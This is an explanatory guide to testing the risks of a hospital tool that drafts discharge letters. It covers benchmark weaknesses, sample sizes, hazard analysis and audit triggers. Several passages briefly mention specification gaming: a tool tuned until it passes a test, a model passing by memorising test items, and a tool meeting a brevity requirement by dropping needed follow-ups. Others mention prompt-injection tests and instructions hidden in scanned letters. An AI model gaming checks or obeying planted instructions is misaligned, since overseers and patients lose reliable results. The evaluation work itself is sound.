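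One claim can cover several mechanisms. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) traces the risk of leaking personal data from catalogue entry to grade. It lists three mechanisms by which a model may reveal data that somebody typed into it, data that it memorised in training, or another customer's data. For the first, it uses published results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three.

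Each percentage falls into a severity band, and the worst band sets the grade, here an E. Averaging the percentages would have given 45% and hidden how easily the model's good behaviour broke down. The bands vary by mechanism. The top one starts at 60% for typed-in data but at 30% for memorised data, because the user does not know that memorised data is exposed. The entry keeps an empty slot for the third mechanism, which has no test yet. Eticas is a commercial auditor and publishes its thresholds in full only for this example, but any team can copy the layout.

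The hospital's tool could miss a follow-up because it never fetched the radiology report, fetched the report but left out the scan, or gave the wrong date. *AI Assurance: A Comprehensive Testing Strategy for Enterprise AI Systems* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the fetching and the writing separately, since the final text alone doesn't show which one failed. The two failures also need different fixes, because better instructions to the model won't help if the report never reached it.

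### Looking for an existing test

A team with a claim to test would look for a published benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions with a scoring method. IBM's open-source tool Risk Atlas Nexus, which it now distributes as *AI Atlas Nexus*, is meant to help teams find suitable benchmarks for a given risk.

*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates its tool on a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. The user describes the system and chooses a risk taxonomy, and a language model picks out the risks that seem relevant. When the user selects a risk, such as "confabulation" (the US standards institute's term for invented content), the tool shows its definition, similar risks in other taxonomies, related controls and any related benchmarks. These links come from a knowledge graph, a network of records joined by labelled relationships, which can also hold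 datasets. Mitigations are either detectors, which run alongside a system and flag bad inputs or outputs, or recommended actions from the institute's risk framework.

The links between taxonomies are the most developed part, while the links to tests are less complete. *AI Risk Atlas* acknowledges that most benchmarks don't relate their results to risks, and asks outsiders to contribute the missing connections. IBM's package page describes the links from risks to actions as "proposed", and lists only one extension for running evaluations, which tests robustness. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report over 5,700 visits to the demonstration and positive informal feedback, but do not report how often a suggested benchmark fits the risk.

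A correct link can also lead the hospital to the wrong test. IBM's atlas defines hallucination as content that is untrue to the model's input or training data. A letter that leaves out a scan may contain only true sentences, so it could pass a hallucination benchmark.

Automatic labelling spreads such links faster than people check them. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes software that writes a summary card for a benchmark and uses Risk Atlas Nexus to add risk labels. Another program checks the card's statements against the source documents, but not whether the card is complete. A card that lists only Portuguese passes even if the benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few Portuguese questions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) import the risk labels unchanged into a public site covering 635 benchmarks. They found that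 the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, so users often have little to check a label against.

In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues at IBM (2026) tested a related kind of link, between a use and a risk. They took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, removed the names, and had a language model rewrite each as a description of a system that had not yet failed. They added 120 invented pairs of a use and a risk that did not apply to it. Their software searched for evidence and classified each risk as relevant or not.

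| Wording given to the software | Real risks missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a risk" | 4 | 33 |
| "This is not a risk" | 23 | 11 |

The change in wording raised the number of missed risks almost sixfold, though overall accuracy was almost the same both times, at 88% and 89%. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that the wording makes little difference. The software also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk. In one case, based on the property company Zillow's inaccurate price predictions, it found papers about accurate house-price models and rejected the risk. The hospital could use such a tool to find papers to read, but not to remove a risk from its list.

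A slower method is to make the links by hand. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) links 19 benchmarks to specific harms, then links those harms to the broad risk categories in the EU's code of practice. Linking a benchmark to a specific harm requires someone to explain how a low score would lead to that harm. Without this step, broad categories can mislead. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found that 88.2% of the benchmark questions it examined related to "harmful manipulation" and 0.4% to loss of control. The first figure is high almost entirely because questions about hallucination and bias counted towards manipulation.

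### When a good score does not support the claim

Suppose the supplier responds to the hospital's claim with a score of 99% on a medical summarisation benchmark. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for questioning that score, called BenchRisk. Under this method, a benchmark fails when it leads its user to a wrong or unsupported decision. The paper identifies 57 failure modes and 196 measures against them, in five dimensions, from the documentation of 26 benchmarks.

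| Dimension | One of BenchRisk's failure modes | How it could mislead the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The task is too broad for the questions to cover | No test record has a follow-up in a scanned letter |
| Correctness | A language model wrote the questions | The records are tidier than real notes |
| Consistency | The evaluator performs poorly on every system | The software that marks the summaries overlooks omissions |
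| Intelligibility | The score comes without its uncertainty | The 99% could come from 100 letters, which is compatible with an omission in 1 letter out of 21 |
| Longevity | Developers can run the test without limit | The supplier has adjusted the tool until it passes |

Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case. A measure that the benchmark's makers have taken reduces one or both, and the benchmark earns the difference:

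points = starting severity − (remaining severity × remaining likelihood)

For example, unlimited runs have a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts them, which cuts the likelihood by 70% and earns it 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56 points. The effects of several measures against one failure mode multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it. BenchRisk adds up the points in each dimension and converts the total to a scale from 0 (no risk reduced) to 100 (all known risk removed).

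All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses in at least one dimension, and their average scores ranged from 13 to 74. Longevity was usually the weakest dimension. AILuminate scored 75 on it and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, but no other benchmark exceeded 28, and six scored zero. Sixteen had no safeguards against defining their task too broadly. The privacy part of DecodingTrust, the benchmark behind the Eticas example, averaged 28 and scored zero for longevity.

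These scores rate precautions rather than measured errors, and they depend on judgement. Five reviewers who scored one benchmark separately all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. The top scorer, AILuminate, shares an author with BenchRisk, and McGregor and colleagues plan to accept benchmark makers' own statements without asking for proof. The list of failure modes is therefore more useful to the hospital than the ranking. The team can ask the same questions about the supplier's benchmark and its own test.

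A 99% score wouldn't be enough even if the benchmark were flawless. One omission in every 100 drafts means 400 omissions a year, and the score doesn't measure how many of those a doctor would catch.

### Building tests from real failures

The hospital will have to build its own test, and it can draw the difficult cases from published failures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that most of them test known kinds of risk with fixed triggers. Published failures can add triggers that a test writer wouldn't think of.

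At Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned real failures into test cases for *RealHarm*. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and the news, and kept 68 conversations. Each conversation had to involve a text-only language model application, be capable of harming the organisation that deployed it, and have credible evidence such as screenshots. All or much of its exact wording also had to be public, which excludes most failures like the hospital's because discharge letters are private.

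For each conversation, the researchers made a corrected version, which GPT-4o drafted and a person edited. They then ran ten safeguards on the original and corrected conversations to see which safeguards would have raised an alarm. For comparison, they gave three general-purpose models the same task.

| System (selected) | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged (of 68) |
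|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The ten safeguards caught between 10% and 76% of the failures, and the general-purpose models caught between 75% and 90%. The paper's false-positive rates divide false alarms by all alarms, so its counts are safer to use. For example, LLM Guard's published rate is 40%, but it wrongly flagged 51% of the corrected conversations.

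The general-purpose models had an advantage because they received RealHarm's own hazard categories, which came from the same incidents. The scoring favoured the many safeguards that could examine only one message at a time. For these, flagging a hostile question from the user counted as a catch, even if the safeguard missed the bad answer. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating 68 cases as a quantitative benchmark, and all these systems date from early 2025 or before.

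The percentages are more likely to change than the reason for the misses. A filter can't detect a false statement without a reliable source to compare it with, and false information was the most common hazard. Similarly, a filter that checks only the discharge letter can't detect that a scan is missing. The hospital's check has to compare the letter with the notes.

Real failures can also reveal gaps in a set of tests, as a later collection shows. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate reports about AI agents, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They also examined InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 tests. By their mapping, the suite covers three of the registry's 12 types of system, and every test involves an attacker's planted instruction. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker,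 and 87 of them did real harm.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and their counts aren't failure rates. The registry also can't show how many failures safeguards caught, because the sources give no outcome for the safeguards in 390 of the 487 records. But the hospital could make a similar table of its own tests in an afternoon. If every security test involves a planted line and none involves two conflicting medicine lists, the table would show that gap.

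To turn a published case into a test, the team keeps the conditions that led to the failure and replaces the rest. The AI tool Annie's false summary for a London patient left out the severe tonsillitis that had brought the patient to hospital. The hospital could take one of its own past records, remove the patient's identity, and check whether the draft includes the reason for admission. To test follow-ups, it could place the only mention of a scan in a report that arrived after the last ward round. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) likewise expands real uses into detailed test scenarios, which people then verify. A hospital doctor should confirm that each record is realistic and that the expected follow-up is correct.

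The team should also include records in which no follow-up is due. Otherwise a tool that recommends a scan for everyone would get full marks.

These difficult cases are good for finding faults but can't provide a failure rate. If the tool fails on six of 60 records that the team chose for their difficulty, the team can't conclude that it fails on 10% of ordinary patients. The team needs a random sample to estimate that rate.

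### Has the model already seen the test?

One objection to using published cases as tests is that the model may have seen them in training. It might then pass by reproducing a memorized answer, but fail on the next patient whose record differs slightly. McGregor and colleagues note that developers can train on test data by accident as well as on purpose.

The danger depends on what is public. A news story about Annie describes a mistake but doesn't include the full record or a correct summary, so reading it would teach a model little about writing better letters. RealHarm poses more of a danger because anyone can download both the failures and the corrected answers. A supplier could also tune a safeguard to those 68 conversations without improving it on others.

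The strongest remedy is to keep the test private. BenchRisk gives credit for withholding questions and answers from developers and for limiting how often they can run a test. McGregor and colleagues compared models' progress on seven benchmarks and found that scores rose more slowly on the private ARC-AGI test, but they consider seven too few to support a conclusion. Keeping a test private also means outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair. The hospital could let an independent clinician inspect the test without giving the supplier a copy.

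The hospital's own recent records are a good source of test data, since the model is unlikely to have trained on them. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping the test records or training on them, which also protects patients.

If the team uses published cases, removing the names isn't enough, because the model may have memorised the other details. The team should change a fact that changes the correct answer, such as replacing a chest scan in six weeks with a blood test in two. It can then compare results on the original and altered versions. If the tool passes 98 of 100 originals and 88 of 100 altered cases of equal difficulty, memorisation probably explains part of the first score. The team should also hold some cases back until the final test, since its own developers can overfit to a test as easily as a supplier can.

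### How many letters to test

Suppose every letter has the same probability p of missing a follow-up, and each passes or fails independently of the others. The probability that n letters all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the team wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, it takes the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

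p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is often called the rule of three. To lower the bound to 1 in 2,000, the team needs about 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 letters without a failure. The exact number is 5,990.

The 95% confidence describes the method. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000 or worse, at most 5% of such tests would come out clean. The 95% is not the chance that the tool meets the claim, because that chance also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test. The calculation also relies on several assumptions.

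| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letters fail independently | The 6,000 letters are ten versions for each of 600 patients, and all ten pass or fail together | The team really has 600 trials, and the bound is 1 in 200 |
| The sample resembles real use | The team leaves out long stays | The bound doesn't apply to patients with long stays |
| The reviewer notices every failure | The reviewer finds only 80% | The bound rises to 1 in 1,600, and the team needs 7,500 letters |
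| The tool stays the same | The supplier changes the model halfway through | Each version has 3,000 trials and a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
| The team counts every failure | It corrects a fault and repeats the same letters | The clean repeat isn't valid evidence, and the team needs new letters |

A clean run is hard to achieve even with a good tool. If the true rate is 1 in 6,000, three times better than the claim requires, the tool has only a 37% chance of getting through 6,000 letters without a failure. To allow for one failure and keep the same bound, the team would need to plan a test of about 9,500 letters from the start.

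At ten minutes a letter, checking 6,000 would take one reviewer 1,000 hours, or 125 working days. The ranking allowed 20 days. The hospital can save most of this time by splitting the claim into two parts:

omissions in signed letters = omissions in drafts × share that doctors miss

If fewer than 1 in 200 drafts has an omission, and doctors miss fewer than 1 in 10 of those, then fewer than 1 in 2,000 signed letters has one. To have 95% confidence that both limits hold, the team can require 97.5% for each, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 3.7. The team then needs 736 drafts with no omissions, and doctors must find the planted omission in each of 36 other drafts. Checking the 736 takes about 15 days, which leaves five days for testing the doctors.

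The saving depends on extra assumptions. The planted omissions have to resemble those the tool makes. If the tool tends to leave out the same follow-ups that doctors overlook, the multiplied estimate will understate the risk. The team should hide the 36 among ordinary drafts, because people who expect a trap read more carefully, and spread them over many doctors, because 36 successes by one careful doctor are weak evidence about the others.

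### Recording the result

Suppose the test finds two omissions in the 736 drafts, and the doctors find all 36 planted ones. The observed rate in drafts is 1 in 368, well below 1 in 200, but with two failures the bound is about 1 in 100.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 2,000 signed letters leave out a necessary follow-up |
| Sample | 736 patients chosen at random from the general wards, one draft each; 36 further drafts with planted omissions |
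| Version | Tool, model and instructions as on the first day of testing |
| Result | Two omissions in drafts; doctors found all 36 planted omissions |
| Bound for signed letters | About 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
| Conclusion | Claim not supported, but not shown to be false |
| Remaining risk | Up to 40 omissions and two severe harms a year, so Moderate against a Low tolerance |
| Cause | Both scans appeared only in reports filed after the last ward round |
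| Next step | Correct the cause and test new letters |

"Not supported" is different from "failed", because the true rate could well be below 1 in 2,000 and a larger test might have shown it. But that possibility isn't enough for the hospital to launch, because the people responsible agreed a tolerance before they saw the result.

### Fixing the fault and testing again

The team can look for remedies in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's mitigation database. Researchers built it by screening more than 12,000 records and asking 104 experts for further suggestions. Each measure is labelled by risk, people responsible, stage, what it is meant to achieve and how it brings about change. A language model helped assign the labels, which the researchers checked against those of human reviewers. The hospital could filter for measures that an organisation using AI can apply before launch.

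The search will produce general ideas, since the researchers left out documents that cover only one sector. The database also lists proposed measures without showing whether they work. An earlier version, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), likewise did not assess the measures' effectiveness or cost, or how they affect one another. Each remedy's effectiveness is therefore another claim to test. Suppose the hospital adds a checklist that copies all outstanding requests from the radiology system and displays them beside the draft. The team has to show that the list is complete and that doctors use it.

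MITRE's pilot with a hospital robot shows why one round is rarely enough. The prototype was meant to find a patient's room, identify the patient, measure vital signs with a camera and enter them in the medical record. Robbins and colleagues wrote down the robot's purpose and requirements while building it. They included needs that an ordinary safety review might leave out, such as not wasting patients' and staff's time.

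Many of the risks in the first assessment seemed unimportant, but two hazards stood out. If the robot mistook one patient for another, the wrong readings would go into a record and could lead to the wrong treatment. The team also expected the robot to get lost often, which would delay care. Tests supported both judgements. The team redesigned the software so that the robot could confuse two patients only if several unlikely, independent failures coincided. It also added a separate positioning system, similar to an indoor GPS, to check where the robot was.

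The team assessed the completed system again and identified 58 risks. This count isn't directly comparable with the first round's two, because those were hazards, each with several risks of its own, and the second round examined a finished system in more detail. But the new parts had also introduced failure modes of their own, which the team had designed to end without harm. The team tested the risks offline, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants, and concluded that they were adequately controlled, though some components could still improve. Robbins and colleagues don't report the number of trials or failures, so outsiders can't calculate a bound like the hospital's. During the pilot, the team drafted the plan's arrangements for monitoring and later changes but didn't put them into practice.

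The hospital's checklist could also fail in new ways. Doctors might read the list and stop reading the notes, so they would miss a follow-up that a consultant mentioned to the patient but only a nurse wrote down. The second test should include some planted omissions that the checklist can't show. It also needs a fresh random sample, because the team designed the remedy around the two failures it had already found.

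## Checking what the catalogue missed

The hospital's team could work through all 24 of MIT's subdomains, test or dismiss every entry that could apply, and still miss something that could go wrong with the tool. The typical framework behind the repository covers only a third of the subdomains, and many failures never reach a public record. Even a catalogue without those gaps would leave out some of the hospital's risks.

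### Why a complete pass is not enough

A catalogue entry describes the systems that existed when it was written. If the supplier's next release can book the follow-up scans mentioned in its drafts, an error in a draft could lead to a wrong booking before any doctor has read it. Entries about software that drafts text don't cover this risk, and although those about AI agents might, the team dismissed them when the tool could not act by itself.

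Other risks exist in only one place, and a catalogue editor who has never worked there could not have written an entry about them. At this hospital, for example, radiologists file many reports in the evening, after the doctors who know the patients have gone home. (The hospital's details and figures in this section are illustrative.)

MITRE ran into this problem in the pilot whose designers had captured too little specialist knowledge. Some concerns in that pilot matched nothing that Robbins and colleagues expected a knowledge base to contain. A general metric can show whether a summary agrees with its source, but only someone who knows the work would notice that it was the wrong source.

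Failures can also arise between parts that each work as intended. Suppose the records system marks a scan report as provisional until a consultant countersigns it, and the tool reads only final reports to avoid repeating mistakes. Both rules are sensible, but together they keep a recommended scan out of every letter the tool drafts before the countersignature.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of leading AI developers and use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system from one part of it. Medicine offers a precedent in radiation therapy, where a professional task group found that errors came more often from workflow and process than from equipment and software, according to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*.

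### Khlaaf's case for starting from the setting

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a list of possible harms does not show how a harm applies to a particular system, what it would lead to, how likely it is or how to look for it. Khlaaf therefore argues that assessors have to start with an "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly.

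The idea comes from self-driving vehicles. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose AI model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

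Khlaaf also points out that a system can do harm while meeting its specification. If the supplier designed the hospital's tool to write short letters, the tool could keep a letter short by leaving out the reason for a scan, and the family doctor might then cancel the scan as unnecessary.

The best argument for catalogues is that people who start from their own setting tend to think of risks they already know. A pharmacist will think of wrong drugs, but perhaps not of an instruction hidden in a scanned letter. The Farsight study gives this argument some support, since its users went on to name more harms, though not more serious ones.

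Khlaaf's own method also supports the defence. Assessors must consider every subcategory of five categories (the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, protected characteristics and the organisation's assets), even those that do not look like risks. This is a checklist, but assessors also record what would trigger each hazard and what would follow. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier's training data represents some groups poorly, someone uses the classifier on a patient with non-white skin, and the risk of a missed cancer rises.

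The hospital can do the same with MIT's heading "unequal performance across groups", using what it knows about the ward to identify a specific hazard. For example, interpreters' notes might reach the record as scanned pages, which the tool reads poorly, so a patient who needed an interpreter goes home with an incomplete letter.

Khlaaf therefore argues convincingly against using a list as proof of completeness, but not against using one as a prompt. The work is also a position paper that includes three worked hazards but no trial, and it leaves others to estimate likelihood. Defining the setting for a tool is useful only if the team also considers how people will use the tool outside it. For example, a busy psychiatrist might paste notes into a tool that the hospital has approved only for general wards.

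A team can reduce the conflict between the two approaches by writing its own list of hazards before it opens a catalogue. The catalogue can then add to the list without limiting it.

### A short hazard analysis of the tool

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to write that first list. Its developers, Leveson and Thomas, treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and rules. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted the method for AI. It has four steps:

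1. Decide which losses matter, where the system's boundary lies, and which states of the system (hazards) could lead to a loss.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which can be harmful because somebody takes them, fails to take them or takes them at the wrong time.
4. Work out the circumstances that could cause each one, and turn these into safety requirements.

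The hospital's team wants to prevent two losses, harm to a patient and delayed treatment. The two hazards it chooses are a signed letter that gives the family doctor a wrong or incomplete picture, and a correct letter that arrives too late or leads to no action. The second is easy to forget when everyone is checking the text. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, an evaluation of a drafting tool at a Dutch academic hospital, notes that delayed or inadequate summaries increase the risk of medication errors and preventable readmissions.

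The team draws the boundary to include the family doctor. The supplier controls the model, the tool selects records and writes the draft, the hospital doctor edits and signs it, and the family doctor acts on it. Each can act wrongly because of a wrong assumption about the others. In STPA, a controller's process model is its picture of what it controls. The hospital doctor's process model might include the belief that the draft covers the whole stay, when it covers only what was on file at noon.

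A full description of an unsafe action includes the controller, the action, the context, the hazard, and whether the problem is doing, omitting or mistiming the action. For example, the hospital doctor signs the letter too early, while a scan report is outstanding, so the family doctor gets an incomplete picture. The last column of the table is the team's judgement, which the team would have to confirm by searching.

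| Unsafe action | How it could happen | Would a catalogue have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor signs without reading the draft | The last 50 drafts were correct, and the ward is busy | Yes, under overreliance |
| The tool lists a stopped drug | The record holds two medicine lists, and the tool cannot tell which is current | Partly: false information is a standard entry, but the two lists are local |
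| The supplier changes the model without telling the hospital | The contract does not require notice | Partly: MITRE's Landscape prompts a question about it |
| The doctor deletes a correct line | The doctor distrusts the tool and remembers an earlier plan | Unlikely: this is the reverse of overreliance |
| The doctor signs before the last scan report arrives | The tool drafts at noon, radiologists file in the evening, and nothing reopens a signed letter | No |
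| Nobody signs the letter for a week | The draft is waiting for a doctor who has moved to another ward | No |
| Neither doctor books the scan | The notes said who should book it, but the tool shortened this to "scan in six weeks" | No |

A published hazard analysis can help with the fourth row even if a catalogue does not. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists both aversion to the software and over-reliance on it as hazards. A hospital that only warns its doctors against trusting the software could therefore make aversion more common.

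The failure in the last row is the hardest to find by testing the text, because everything in the letter is true. The letter would pass a test that checks only whether it mentions the scan. So the hospital's claim about follow-ups should also require the letter to name who will book the scan.

The analysis also shows that the doctor's check can't catch a follow-up recommendation that a radiologist has not yet written. In the hospital's earlier test, doctors found all 36 omissions that the team had planted, but those follow-ups were already in the notes. With the hospital's new checklist, the doctor can see that a report is due, but the recommendation may arrive after the letter has gone.

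Three new requirements follow from the last three rows. If a report arrives after the letter is signed, the system must alert a named doctor and reopen the letter. If a draft stays unsigned for 24 hours, it must pass to whoever is on duty. Every follow-up must name the person responsible for booking it. The team can test the first two with made-up patients in an afternoon, without running the language model.

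Seven rows chosen for illustration can't show that STPA finds more than a catalogue, and Rismani and colleagues don't show it either. They applied STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, software that adjusts insulin doses, and text-to-image models for storyboards. They found that its steps carried over to AI with some adaptation, but they did the analyses themselves and did not compare STPA with another method. STPA can also be slow. The insulin case involved monthly meetings for eight months, and the storyboard case took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

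### Comparing prompts with structured analysis

Better comparisons exist outside AI, including one involving the same kind of drug as the hospital's example. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients on the anticoagulant warfarin. They ran two workshops on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

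One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), which resembles a checklist. For each task, the facilitators asked what would happen if, for example, nobody obtained the patient list. The other group used a health care version of failure mode and effects analysis (HFMEA), rating each failure and deciding which needed further analysis.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
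| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Matched by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The two counts of matched risks differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had recorded as a single item. More than half of the risks on each list had no match on the other. The HFMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and none of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list. Seven had no match at all, including the recording of a wrong dose.

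The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both groups missed. If a partial match counts as half, the lists had about 23 risks in common. The HFMEA group therefore found 23 of the SWIFT group's 61 risks. If it found the same share of all the risks in the service, then:

total risks ≈ 61 × 72 ÷ 23 ≈ 191

Potts and colleagues used a slightly different formula and got 190. Together the groups found about 110 (61 + 72 − 23), which leaves about 80 that neither found. The calculation assumes that the groups searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. In practice, both groups tend to find the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

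Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but both groups largely missed it. The task diagram covered only what the service controlled, so neither method led people to look further. The HFMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the process. If the hospital's diagram ended at the doctor's signature, its team could easily miss the risk that nobody books the scan.

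This study is weak evidence about which method is better, because the HFMEA group had about three times as long and consisted of different people. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two groups applied the same method to the same process but found only a few of the same risks. Much of the difference between the lists may therefore come from who took part.

Few other fields have the evidence to show what a catalogue missed. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 used failure mode and effects analysis. Only 12 used two methods, so most had no second list of hazards to compare with the first.

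The hospital can make its own comparison with four people. Two search the catalogues while the other two do the hazard analysis, and the pairs do not talk until both have finished. Suppose the first pair lists 30 concerns and the second 24, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60. The pairs have found 42 between them, so about 18 may be missing. That estimate is too rough to report as a result, but it is a good reason to hold another session with different people, such as a family doctor and a ward clerk.

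### A prototype for outside assurance

An outsider may notice what the team takes for granted. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process for assurance professionals who did not build the system. It has four parts:

- a matrix that shows who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for each role, from leaders to the people the system affects
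- a "maturity matrix", which rates both the way people worked and the results on four levels, from lagging to industry-leading
- a template for the final report, with an overall grade

One possible grade is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so an organisation that withholds its records cannot pass by default.

The researchers tried the process on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm, and seven about a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They then presented the process to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance and asked for their opinions.

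The interviews revealed problems that would be hard to find in a catalogue of AI risks. The firm built its tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, who responded badly to the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, one user wanted to know what effect the model was having but had no way to find out.

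Most of the experts thought the process was comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it was too high-level, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. An interviewee at the housing agency doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

This is early evidence. Kim and colleagues ran both pilots themselves and did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they tested the part of the process that examines how people worked but not the part that examines results. They found their experts through professional contacts and judged effectiveness without a comparison group. Part of the funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells assurance services.

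The hospital can use the interviews without adopting the whole process. A pharmacist from another hospital could spend a day asking ward doctors, clerks and family doctors how letters get written and what happens to them. The best time to do this is before the hospital signs a contract, because in both pilots staff changed during the project and some of their knowledge was lost.

### When to repeat the search

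Even a thorough assessment goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding. When an important assumption stops being true, the finding should lapse automatically. For example, the hospital's finding about follow-ups might apply only to the current model version and records system, on the general wards, with a doctor checking every draft.

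The change protocol in MITRE's assurance plan serves the same purpose. It specifies which changes to the system or its surroundings require the team to repeat all or part of the process.

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The supplier installs a new version | The main tests, on new letters; the catalogue search and hazard analysis as well if the tool can do something new |
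| New use | The psychiatric wards want the tool | The search on intended use, the hazard analysis, and tests on those wards' letters |
| Change in the setting | The hospital replaces its records system or loses a pharmacist | The hazard analysis of the affected steps, then any tests that relied on them |
| New matching incident | Another hospital's tool leaves out allergies | A check for the same conditions, and a new test if they exist |
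| Failure at the hospital | A family doctor reports a missing scan | An investigation of the cause, and a check of why the plan did not prevent it |
| Passage of time | A year goes by without any of these | A search of entries added since the last recorded date |

Some triggers are easy to miss. A supplier may not announce a small change to its model, so the contract should require notice. The team can also run the same 50 old records through the tool every week and look for unexpected differences. This could show that something had changed, though it would not measure the tool's error rate.

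The continuous matching that Kornilova and colleagues recommend helps only if somebody reads the alerts, so the plan should name a person to read them and set a deadline. It should also record the alerts the team dismisses, because a series of near matches may reveal a pattern that no single incident does.

### Signs of a box-ticking exercise

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and Kim and colleagues worry about organisations that comply only superficially. A reviewer with only the assurance plan and an hour can still learn a good deal.

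| What to examine | Box-ticking | Sound work |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the risks | It would fit any hospital's software | It names this hospital's wards, records and staff |
| Dismissed entries | "Not applicable", without a reason | A reason that somebody could check, such as "the tool cannot send letters" |
| Origin of the risks | Every risk comes from a catalogue | Some come from staff, hazard analysis or the hospital's own errors |
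| Tolerances | The team set them after it saw the results | They have an earlier date and a named approver |
| Effect of the tests | Nothing changed | A result delayed the launch, narrowed the use or changed the design |
| Unanswered questions | None | The plan lists them, with an owner and a date |
| Expiry | The findings have no conditions | Each finding lists the changes that would end it |

No single sign is conclusive. A simple tool may pass every test the first time, and a team that wants to look careful can invent a few local details. The reviewer should pick one high risk and trace it from its origin through the test and the result to the decision. For the hospital's missing follow-ups, the reviewer would read the letters behind the two failures, ask who changed the tool afterwards, and check that the second test used new patients.

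The reviewer should also choose some of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures rather than only confirm the company's. At the hospital, the reviewer could pick ten signed letters at random, compare them with the patients' records, and phone the family doctors to ask what they did next. If a doctor on the ward can't say what the tool tends to leave out, the training described in the plan has not worked, even if everyone attended it.
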